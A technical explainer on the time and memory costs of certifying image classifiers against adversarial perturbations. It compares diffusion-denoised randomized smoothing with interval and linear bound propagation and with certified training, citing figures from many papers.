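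On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained on clean images certified 4% of images at radius 0.5 without a denoiser and 33% with one. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images certified 52% at that radius, so adding the denoiser gave a little over half the certified accuracy of noise training. At radius 1.0, it gave about a third (14% against 39%).

### Matching the noise to a timestep

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a model learns from images mixed with noise in many proportions. At timestep t the mixture is

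$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; \varepsilon$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t grows. The network receives x_t and t, and learns to estimate x.

Smoothing adds noise of size σ but does not shrink the image. Multiplying the noisy copy by √α_t gives √α_t x + √α_t σε, which is the same mixture if √α_t σ equals √(1 − α_t), or

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

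The program looks up the timestep that satisfies this equation. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so the program first doubles σ. A noise level of 0.25 therefore corresponds to α_t = 0.8, and 0.5 corresponds to α_t = 0.5.

A single diffusion model covers all noise levels, so the operator can change σ without further training. Training on many levels also improves the model's denoising at each one. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 and passed their outputs to the same classifier. At σ = 0.5, the classifier labelled 60.1% of images correctly when the denoiser had been trained only on that level, and 72.3% when it had been trained on the full range.

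To generate an image, a diffusion model normally runs hundreds of times, each time removing some noise and adding a smaller amount of fresh noise. But it estimates the finished image at every step, so Carlini and colleagues keep the first estimate and stop. This takes one forward pass per noisy copy. The estimate is blurry, but classifiers classify it correctly more often than the sharp result of the full process, which tends to contain invented details.

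### Time per certificate

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million, which labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table compares their certified accuracy with Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 and with the best earlier smoothing result at each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Diffusion denoiser | Noise-trained ResNet-50 | Best earlier result |
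|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 49.0% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 37.0% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 29.0% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 19.0% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 12.0% | 23.4% |

Carlini and colleagues suspect that the weak result at radius 3.0 comes from the denoiser adding content that wasn't in the original when an image is very noisy. Using 10,000 noisy copies per image, rather than the 100,000 that smoothing papers normally use, probably contributes too. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows at most three of 10,000 copies to be classified differently from the rest, but about 100 of 100,000.

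If one pass takes time t_D through the denoiser and t_C through the classifier, a certificate from n copies takes

$$n\,(t_D + t_C)$$

Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds "per image" on an A100 at a batch size of 32. This figure more likely describes a whole batch, which gives 47 milliseconds per noisy copy and about eight minutes per certificate. If it does describe a single image, each certificate would take more than four hours, and their 1,000 test images would take about 174 GPU-days at one noise level.

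An independent measurement supports this reading. Lei, Berner and colleagues (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025) timed the same approach on an A800, a variant of the A100, with a smaller classifier of about 90 million parameters, and also timed classical smoothing with 100,000 copies. The other entries in the table are scaled from these two measurements, 232 and 80 seconds.

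| Base classifier | Per noisy copy | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-50 | 0.8 ms | 8 s | 80 s |
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier | 23 ms | 232 s | 39 min |

A vote with the denoiser thus takes 29 times as long, and the certificate takes almost three times as long even with a tenth of the copies. An uncertified prediction from 100 copies takes 2.3 seconds. Stopping early saves more seconds here than with a small network, because an image that needs only 200 copies takes about five seconds. Hu and colleagues call the thousands of passes in smoothing prohibitive.

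The denoiser takes almost all of the 23 milliseconds. Lei and colleagues also timed a variant that classifies each denoised image several times, and each extra classification added only about half a millisecond. A better classifier can therefore raise certified accuracy with little extra compute. With a classifier that labels 81.35% of clean images correctly, Lei and colleagues certified 61.0% of images at radius 0.5, ten points less than Carlini and colleagues with the larger classifier.

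The method has less of an advantage on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100, or two minutes per certificate with 100,000 copies. Certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level therefore took about 14 GPU-days. At radius 0.5, they certified 63.0% of images with a classifier pretrained on a larger data set and 55.7% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. Horváth and colleagues' consistency-trained ResNet-110 certified 57.2%, close to the latter figure, and a network of that type needs only about ten seconds per certificate on an A100.

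### What "free" leaves out

An operator who can download both the diffusion model and the classifier doesn't have to train anything. The compute used to train them has already been spent and is spread over many other uses, though the classifiers were also trained on more data than most of the networks they are compared with. A hospital that wants certificates for its scans may find no suitable diffusion model and would then have to train one.

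The diffusion system saves training time but takes longer to compute each certificate. Horváth and colleagues' consistency-trained ResNet-50 took 340 GPU-hours to train. The diffusion system needs about 150 seconds more per certificate than that network, so the extra time cancels the training time saved after roughly 8,000 certificates. This figure is approximate because the GPUs differed. The diffusion system does certify more ImageNet images at radius 0.5, where the consistency-trained network certifies about 50%.

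Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues' classifier fell from 88.6% without smoothing to 82.8% at σ = 0.25 and 60.0% at σ = 1. The two smoothed figures count only images that were both classified correctly and certified.

Denoising may harm other tasks more than classification. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, denoised images once before passing them to DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. At a high noise level, equivalent to a σ of about 1, performance on clean images dropped by 14% to 33% in classification, segmentation and image retrieval, and depth-estimation error rose by up to 57%. At a very low noise level, clean performance hardly changed, but one attack still cut classification accuracy to 2.2%. The tests used particular attacks, without a vote or a certificate, so they show the damage from denoising but provide little evidence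 about certified robustness.

### More steps and more votes

Several methods spend more compute on each noisy copy in the hope of a steadier vote. *DensePure* (2022) runs several denoising steps and classifies the result. It repeats this K times with different random choices, and the majority of the K labels becomes a single vote in the certificate. With b steps per run, the time per certificate is about

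$$n\,K\,(b\,t_D + t_C)$$

*DiffSmooth* (2023) takes one denoising step, adds a little fresh noise to the denoised image m times, and combines the classifier's m predictions by vote. This takes n(t_D + m t_C), which is much less because the classifier is fast. Lei and colleagues ran all these methods on 500 ImageNet images with 10,000 noisy copies each. The last three columns give certified accuracy.

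| Method | Time per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, one label | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| DensePure, 5 steps, K = 1 | 17 min 8 s | 57.0% | 38.0% | 17.0% |
| DensePure, 5 steps, K = 5 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% |
| DiffSmooth, m = 5 | 4 min 41 s | 59.7% | 34.7% | 18.0% |
| DiffSmooth, m = 15 | 5 min 35 s | 62.2% | 36.4% | 21.6% |

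Using five steps without the inner vote made the results worse at every radius. With five runs per copy, DensePure gained 3.6 points at radius 0.5 and lost three at radius 1.0, using 13.5 times the compute. It took 52 minutes, while the formula predicts about 86; larger batches may explain the difference. In the same 52 minutes, the one-step method could process about 135,000 copies, which would raise the maximum radius from 3.2σ to about 3.9σ.

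Extra denoising steps seem to help most when the classifier is weak. Carlini and colleagues tried a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps and runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, switching from a single step to this sampler raised the accuracy of a Wide-ResNet on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but raised that of a pretrained vision transformer only from 71.6% to 73.1%.

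In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) instead start from pure noise and, at each of up to 20 steps, shift the model's estimate slightly towards the actual input. Each shift reveals something about the input. The method tracks the total using accounting rules from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random output reveals about the data behind it. It stops using the input before the total exceeds what one ordinary noisy copy at level σ would reveal, so the usual formula for the radius still applies.

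Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested 250 ImageNet images and counted those that were correctly labeled and had any certificate. At σ = 1.5, their method reached 44.8% when it took a single final estimate after the last shift and 46.8% when it ran the remaining steps and took five votes, compared with 38.4% for one-step denoising. At σ = 1, one-step denoising was slightly ahead of both versions. The gain at high noise takes a lot of compute, since running 20 steps for each of 10,000 copies would take 76 minutes at 23 milliseconds per pass.

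They also found that inner votes can raise certified accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. The majority of inner votes is usually right on an easy image, which makes the outer vote more decisive, but it can favour a wrong label on a hard image with several plausible labels. For DensePure at σ = 1.5, five inner votes raised certified accuracy from 40.0% to 45.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.0% to 55.2%.

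### Merging the denoiser and the classifier

A diffusion model can classify images without a separate classifier. A diffusion classifier conditions the model on each class in turn, measures its error in predicting the noise added to the image, and picks the class with the smallest error. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) proves a limit on how quickly this classifier's output can change with the input, which gives a certificate directly. It also extends the classifier to noisy images, so that smoothing can certify a larger radius, and reports substantial improvements in certified robustness and computing time.

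The number of passes is still a problem when there are many classes. Each vote, which labels one noisy copy, needs at least one pass per class, or ten passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. With a denoiser the size of the one Carlini and colleagues used, an ImageNet vote would take about 23 seconds, unless the method can rule out most classes early.

Lei and colleagues remove the diffusion model from inference altogether. They train one vision transformer, the representation consistency model (rRCM), to do both jobs in a single pass:

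1. In pretraining, the network receives the same image with the same noise pattern at two neighbouring strengths. It learns to give the two versions similar internal representations, and different images different ones.
2. In fine-tuning, it learns the class labels from noisy images at one noise level, with consistency regularization.

The smaller model, rRCM-B, has 90 million parameters and takes about 0.6 milliseconds per noisy copy. It certifies an image with 10,000 copies in six seconds, 39 times faster than one-step diffusion denoising. The paper's headline 85-fold speedup matches the average speedup over three methods, including DensePure and DiffSmooth.

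| Method | Copies | Time per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 90M classifier | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| Diffusion, 305M classifier | 10,000 | about 8 min | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| rRCM-B | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% |
| rRCM-B-Deep, 177M | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Lei and colleagues claim higher certified accuracy than diffusion-based methods at all radii, but this holds against their own reproduction of Carlini and colleagues' system with the smaller classifier. The original system, helped by extra training data, is seven points ahead of the deeper rRCM at radius 0.5 and three points ahead at 1.0, but behind it at 2.0.

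rRCM-B certifies quickly but takes long to pretrain. Pretraining runs for 600,000 steps of 4,096 images each, or about 1,900 epochs on ImageNet. Each step needs four forward and two backward passes per image. At the speed measured for inference, this takes about 2,900 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning for three noise levels adds roughly 500. Compared with using a diffusion model that somebody else has already trained, rRCM-B would save enough certification time to offset its training time after about 54,000 certificates.

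### Training the classifier on the denoiser's errors

Diffusion denoising remains a common way to build base classifiers, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still relies on it. For an operator who keeps the denoiser, adapting the classifier to its mistakes raises accuracy without adding any time per certificate. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

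$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon})$$

where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise. Any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by σ, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on.

Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on denoised CIFAR-10 images, which raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. Hedayatnia and colleagues train on harder examples, which they make by drawing a noise pattern and adjusting it in M gradient steps so that the denoised image is more likely to mislead the classifier. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with the 552-million-parameter denoiser, an 87-million-parameter classifier and 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

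| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on adjusted noise | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The ImageNet results alone leave the lead over ordinary fine-tuning uncertain, because with only 100 test images the margin of error is up to ten points. Hedayatnia and colleagues found a similar lead on 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 (62.8% against 57.0%).

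The extra training time again depends mostly on the denoiser. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses random noise, needs one denoiser pass per training image. Each of the M adjustments to the noise adds a forward and a backward pass, for a total of about 2M + 1 passes per image. At 23 milliseconds per pass, one epoch on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 8 GPU-hours with random noise and 25 with M = 1, the setting Hedayatnia and colleagues used. An operator does this training once per noise level, and the same system could certify about 390 images in 25 GPU-hours.

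## How do the time and memory of bound propagation grow with the network?

Bound propagation, unlike randomized smoothing, uses the network's weights to compute bounds on the value of each neuron. Loose bounds take about as much time as two forward passes. Tight bounds can take as many passes as the network has neurons, and computing them may require more memory than a GPU has.

### Interval bounds

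Suppose that each input x_j of a linear layer lies within r_j of a centre μ_j. The layer computes y = Wx + b. If all inputs are at their centres, the output is Wμ + b. Moving x_j by up to r_j changes output y_i by up to |W_ij| r_j, and in the worst case all these changes push y_i in the same direction. The output interval therefore has

$$\text{centre} = W\mu + b, \qquad \text{half-width} = |W|\,r$$

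where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero and keeps the rest, so it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

Each layer needs one product with W and one with |W|, so L fully connected layers of width n take about 2Ln² multiplications.

Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and a margin m that has to stay positive:

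$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad m = 3.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$$

The inputs have centre 0 and half-width 1, so each hidden neuron has centre 0 and half-width 2. After the ReLU, both neurons lie between 0 and 2, which gives a lower bound of 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5 for the margin. Interval bounds therefore fail to certify this network, although its true minimum margin is 1.5. The first hidden neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1, so no input brings both to 2. Interval arithmetic still adds the two maximums because it doesn't track which inputs produce them.

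Interval bounds can be loose even without a ReLU. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) add the outputs of the same first layer without applying a ReLU. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4.

The excess multiplies from layer to layer. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much the average interval widens in an untrained network. With Xavier initialization, a common way to set the starting weights, a layer with n inputs widens it by a factor of √n/4. That factor is 8 for 1,024 inputs and 45 for the 32,768 inputs of one layer in the paper's experiments. Five layers with 1,024 inputs each would widen the interval about 33,000-fold.

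Half-widths grow because they are all positive, so nothing cancels when a neuron adds them up. In the ordinary signal, positive and negative terms partly cancel, and standard initialization makes the weights just small enough to keep the sums stable. Training on interval bounds can counteract the growth of the half-widths. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best certified training methods still use intervals despite their looseness.

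### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation (CROWN) keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs, so that opposing effects can cancel. Linear layers pose no problem, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. If a neuron's interval [l, u] lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, and the ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero for every allowed input. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

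$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN uses α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise.

To bound an output from below, the method works backward:

1. It writes the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations.
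2. It replaces each activation with its lower line if the coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative.
3. It substitutes the formula of the preceding linear layer and collects terms.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain, and then takes the minimum over the allowed inputs.

Over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the minimum of a linear function a·x + c is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in a.

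In the small network, both hidden neurons lie between −2 and 2, so the upper line for each is z/2 + 1. Both activations have negative coefficients in the margin, which gives

$$m \;\ge\; 3.5 - \left(\tfrac{z_1}{2}+1\right) - \left(\tfrac{z_2}{2}+1\right) = 1.5 - \tfrac{z_1+z_2}{2} = 1.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; 0.5$$

The x₂ terms cancel, and the network is certified. The bound is still below the true minimum of 1.5 because the upper lines overestimate the ReLU near zero.

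A better choice of α can tighten the bound in networks where the bound depends on the lower lines. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes α-CROWN as an optimisation over a family of such lines. α-CROWN adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent. Each adjustment repeats the bound computation, so twenty adjustments take at least twenty times as long as computing the bound once.

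### What the running time depends on

The two lines depend on l and u, so CROWN needs these limits for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It gets the tightest limits by treating each hidden layer in turn as the output and running a separate backward pass from it.

A backward pass from a layer of n neurons carries an n × n matrix of coefficients. Passing this matrix through an earlier layer of the same width takes about n³ multiplications. The pass from layer k goes through k − 1 earlier layers and uses one matrix for lower bounds and another for upper bounds, so the total for all L layers is about L²n³ multiplications. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) gives the same growth rate for DeepPoly, an equally tight method.

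For a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons each, a forward pass takes 10 million multiplications, interval bounds take 20 million, and full linear bounds take about 90 billion, or about 9,000 times as many as the forward pass. Doubling the width multiplies the work by four for interval bounds and by eight for linear bounds. Doubling the depth multiplies it by two for interval bounds and by four for linear bounds.

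The figure of 9,000 is also the number of hidden neurons. Each neuron needs a lower and an upper bound, and each bound travels back through half of the network on average, so the total is about one pass per neuron. At that rate, a network with 65,000 neurons takes roughly 65,000 passes per image, not far below the 100,000 that standard smoothing takes.

Most programs avoid part of this work. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that automatically derives linear bounds for networks of almost any structure. It is the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report on. Xu and colleagues compare several ways to combine the bounds, each with a growth rate that depends on a different dimension of the network. The last column of the table applies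 these rates to a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, leaving out constant factors for the linear methods.

| Method | Time grows with | Approximate forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals throughout | neither inputs nor outputs | 2 |
| Intervals for hidden layers, linear bounds for the output | number of outputs | 10 |
| Linear bounds carried forward from the input | number of perturbed inputs | 3,000 |
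| Backward pass from every layer | number of hidden neurons | 65,000 |

The second method, CROWN-IBP, runs only one backward pass, with one row of coefficients per class. Skipping the other backward passes makes the bounds less precise, according to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), which describes a newer program with the same option. The forward method suits networks with few inputs and many outputs, but for ImageNet it would need 150,528 coefficients per neuron.

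Image resolution affects the full backward method most. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples both the number of neurons in each convolutional layer and the time a forward pass takes, so the full method takes about 16 times as long.

Xu and colleagues measured the first two methods in training, on four GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. For a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, intervals took 1.9 times as long as standard training and 1.6 times the memory. Linear bounds on the ten outputs raised both to about 4.7 times, and for ResNeXt, a more complex network, to about nine times. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the linear bounds ran out of memory for all four networks they tested. (Loss fusion, a technique for training, removes the dependence on the number of classes.)

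### Why memory runs out first

*Certified but Private* (2026) explains that the coefficient matrix in a backward pass has a row for each neuron that the pass is bounding and a column for each neuron in the layer it has reached. In a fully connected network, this matrix is about the size of a weight matrix. In a convolutional network, it is far larger than the layer's set of weights, because a convolution reuses a few weights at every position in the image.

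For example, a layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 neurons. A 3 × 3 convolution between two such layers has about 37,000 weights, which take up 0.15 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. A dense coefficient matrix between the same layers has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 gigabytes, and the lower and upper bounds each require one. The GPUs in the 2026 competition have 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. On ImageNet, a layer with 64 channels of size 112 × 112 has 802,816 neurons, and one dense matrix would take up 2.6 terabytes.

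Most of these entries are zero. With 3 × 3 filters, a neuron depends on a 3 × 3 patch of the layer before it, a 5 × 5 patch two layers back and a 7 × 7 patch three layers back. Going back through a layer with filter width f and stride s widens a patch from w to (w − 1)s + f. Müller and colleagues store only the coefficients inside this patch. The table shows the effect on one matrix, assuming 64 channels and stride 1 throughout.

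| Layer | Dense matrix | Patch one layer back | Patch ten layers back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 32 × 32 | 17 GB | 0.15 GB | 7.4 GB |
| 64 × 112 × 112 | 2.6 TB | 1.8 GB | 91 GB |

The saving shrinks with depth, and after 16 layers the patch covers the entire 32 × 32 image. Larger strides make it grow faster.

The convolution doesn't need to be stored as a full matrix either. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) recommends applying it and its transpose with ordinary convolution routines when images are large. The coefficients of the bounds still take up memory.

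Each row of coefficients is independent of the others, so a program can also save memory by processing the neurons in batches. In batches of 1,000 neurons, a dense matrix takes 0.26 gigabytes for the CIFAR-10 layer and 3.2 gigabytes for the ImageNet layer. Batching does not reduce the total number of multiplications. Processing several images together uses more memory, since each image needs its own coefficients.

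Another option is to spread the matrices over several GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Splitting both weights and coefficients between two GPUs cut peak memory from 26.8 gigabytes to 13.5 on each. In deeper networks, their program had to use intervals for some hidden layers to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. With six layers of 256 neurons, this changed the output bounds by more than 700 units, which makes them useless. Splitting only the storage of the weights left the bounds unchanged, but cut peak memory by only 34% to 39% on wide fully connected networks.

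Verifiers that split unstable neurons into cases must also store the unresolved cases. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN ran out of memory before its 120-second limit on some networks for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

### Bounding only the unstable neurons

Bound propagation handles the ReLU of a stable neuron exactly, so tighter limits on that neuron would not improve the result. Müller and colleagues' program, GPUPoly, therefore starts with a quick interval pass and runs backward passes only for the neurons that this pass does not show to be stable. It rechecks the limits during the backward pass and drops each neuron once they show it is stable. The final bounds are the same as with full backward passes.

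How much time this saves depends on how the network was trained. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 on a V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory. The first two networks are tested on all 10,000 test images and the others on 1,000. The verifiers only process images that the network classifies correctly. DiffAI is a form of certified training.

| Network and training | Neurons | ℓ∞ radius | Correct images | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly | GPUPoly, median time |
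|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, standard | 3,010 | 1/500 | 5,607 | 0 | 4,519 | 8.0 ms |
| Convolutional, CROWN-IBP | 230,000 | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 | 3.8 ms |
| ResNet18, PGD | 558,000 | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18, DiffAI | 558,000 | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34, DiffAI | 967,000 | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The two ResNet18s are the same size, but the one from adversarial training takes over 20,000 times as long to verify, even at a radius 16 times smaller. Verifying its 823 images at 397 seconds each would take about 90 hours. The number of neurons is therefore a poor predictor of running time unless one also knows how many are unstable.

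The median time for the network of almost a million neurons is 34.5 milliseconds, about the length of one video frame. But that network classifies only 35.6% of the images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 22.9%. A few images also take orders of magnitude longer than the median because they leave many neurons unstable.

Tighter bounds are worth the extra computation only where faster, looser bounds fail to prove robustness. On the convolutional network, which was trained with CROWN-IBP bounds, GPUPoly took 14 times as long as CROWN-IBP and proved nine more of the 4,540 images robust. On the fully connected network with standard training, CROWN-IBP proved none of the images robust, while GPUPoly proved four fifths of them robust.

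GPUPoly's times include the time spent protecting against rounding errors. It stores each coefficient as a small interval that contains every value rounding could produce, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. CROWN-IBP has no such protection, so rounding could in principle make one of its proofs false.

### Perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm

Linear bounds work much worse for ℓ2 perturbations because the standard method encloses the ℓ2 ball in a box before bounding each ReLU with lines. The bounds therefore also cover the box's distant corners, which the attacker cannot reach.

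Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the slopes of the standard method and recompute only the constant term, this time for the ball itself. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie in a circle of radius 1 around zero. The box gives

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) \;\ge\; -\tfrac{x_1}{2}-\tfrac{x_2}{2}-1$$

For points inside the circle, the constant can rise from −1 to −0.71, an improvement by a factor of √2. With n neurons, the improvement can reach a factor of √n.

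The better constant comes from semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that accounts for how neurons vary together. The time needed to solve such a problem for a whole network grows with the cube of the number of neurons, which makes it impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN adds only one adjustable number per layer to α-CROWN.

Chiu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to have a small Lipschitz constant, then tested it on 200 images with an ℓ2 radius of 8/255. The network had about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights, and they ran the test on a V100 GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory.

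| Method | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN, which also splits neurons | 5.0% | 289 s |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |

A PGD attack left 72.5% of the images correctly classified, so SDP-CROWN came within nine points of the most that any method could certify. The simple Lipschitz bound certified far more images than α-CROWN in a tiny fraction of the time, so it is the sensible first check on a network of this kind. The radius here was 0.03, about a sixteenth of the 0.5 that smoothing papers commonly report. Smoothing takes only about ten seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

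### Attention layers

Transformers are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply together values that depend on the input, whereas an ordinary linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Each attention score is a sum of products of query and key entries, and the layer then multiplies the normalised scores by the value vectors.

If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives a linear lower bound on the product:

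$$xy \;\ge\; l_y\,x + l_x\,y - l_x l_y$$

The upper bound works similarly. Its error can be as large as the width of x's interval times the width of y's, so doubling both widths quadruples it. For a ReLU, the error of the upper line is at most a quarter of the interval's width and only doubles when the width doubles. Loose bounds from earlier layers therefore increase the error more in an attention layer than in a ReLU layer.

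A product is also never stable unless one of its factors is constant, so a program like GPUPoly has nothing to skip. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, represents an image as 197 tokens with 768 values each. Computing the attention scores in one layer takes 197² × 768, or about 30 million, products, and applying them takes as many again. The same layer has only about 600,000 ordinary activation units.

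Xu and colleagues computed bounds for transformers that classify short movie reviews as positive or negative. Their attacker may replace up to six words with synonyms. A transformer with standard training classified 82.0% of the reviews correctly. Intervals certified 0.6%, linear bounds carried forward certified 35.0%, and adding a backward pass from the output raised this to 38.7%. When the attacker could replace only one word, linear bounds with the backward pass certified 65.0%, but intervals still certified only 0.6%. Intervals treat each word separately, so they cannot use a limit on the number of replacements.

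Certified training again made far more difference than tighter bounds. Xu and colleagues trained a transformer using intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. It classified 78.5% of the reviews correctly, and they certified 77.4% against six replacements.

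## How much more does it cost to train with interval and linear bounds?

Certified training includes the bounds in the training loss, so the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. A training step takes about twice as long as a standard step with interval bounds, and about four times as long with a linear bounding pass. The first recipes took far more compute than the longer steps alone would require, because they ran for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). Later recipes need a few hundred epochs at most.

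### The worst-case loss

Interval bounds give each class score a lower and an upper limit that hold for every allowed perturbation. IBP training combines these limits into one set of worst-case scores ẑ for an image of class y:

$$\hat z_y = \text{lower limit of } f_y, \qquad \hat z_i = \text{upper limit of } f_i \;\text{ for } i \ne y$$

The method then computes the usual cross-entropy loss from these scores. Cross-entropy rises when the correct class's score falls or any other score rises, so no allowed perturbation can produce a larger loss.

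For example, suppose a frog photo scores 2.0 for "frog", 0.5 for "cat" and 0.2 for "ship", for a loss of 0.33. If the intervals are 1 to 3 for "frog", −1 to 2 for "cat" and 0 to 0.5 for "ship", the worst-case scores are 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, and the loss is 1.46. Training lowers this loss by raising the lower limit for "frog" and reducing the upper limits for the other classes. Once the lower limit for "frog" is above both upper limits, the image has a certificate.

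Sven Gowal and colleagues made this kind of training effective in 2018. As Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe it, the original recipe mixes the loss L on the clean image with the worst-case loss:

$$\kappa\, L(f(x), y) + (1-\kappa)\, L(\hat z, y)$$

The weight κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and falls to one half.

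Interval bounds take two matrix products per layer instead of one. Backpropagation goes through both, so its compute also doubles, and a training step takes about 2T. Computing the clean loss adds up to another T.

### One linear bounding pass

CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, tightens the bounds used in the loss by adding one linear backward pass from the output. That pass computes one row of coefficients per class, so its time and memory grow with the number of classes.

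Xu and colleagues removed this dependence with loss fusion, which bounds the loss itself instead of each class's margin. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L = \log \sum_i \exp\left(f_i - f_y\right)$$

The sum is a single number, so a backward pass that starts from it needs only one row of coefficients. Over any interval, an exponential lies below the line joining its end points, and the method uses this line as its upper bound. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the logarithm of the upper bound on the sum is an upper bound on the loss.

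Mao and colleagues count 2T for the interval pass and 2T for the linear pass, a total of 4T per step regardless of the number of classes.

However, loss fusion seems to lower certified accuracy somewhat. Shi and colleagues trained the same network with CROWN-IBP for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and certified 33.1% of the test images without loss fusion and 31.2% with it.

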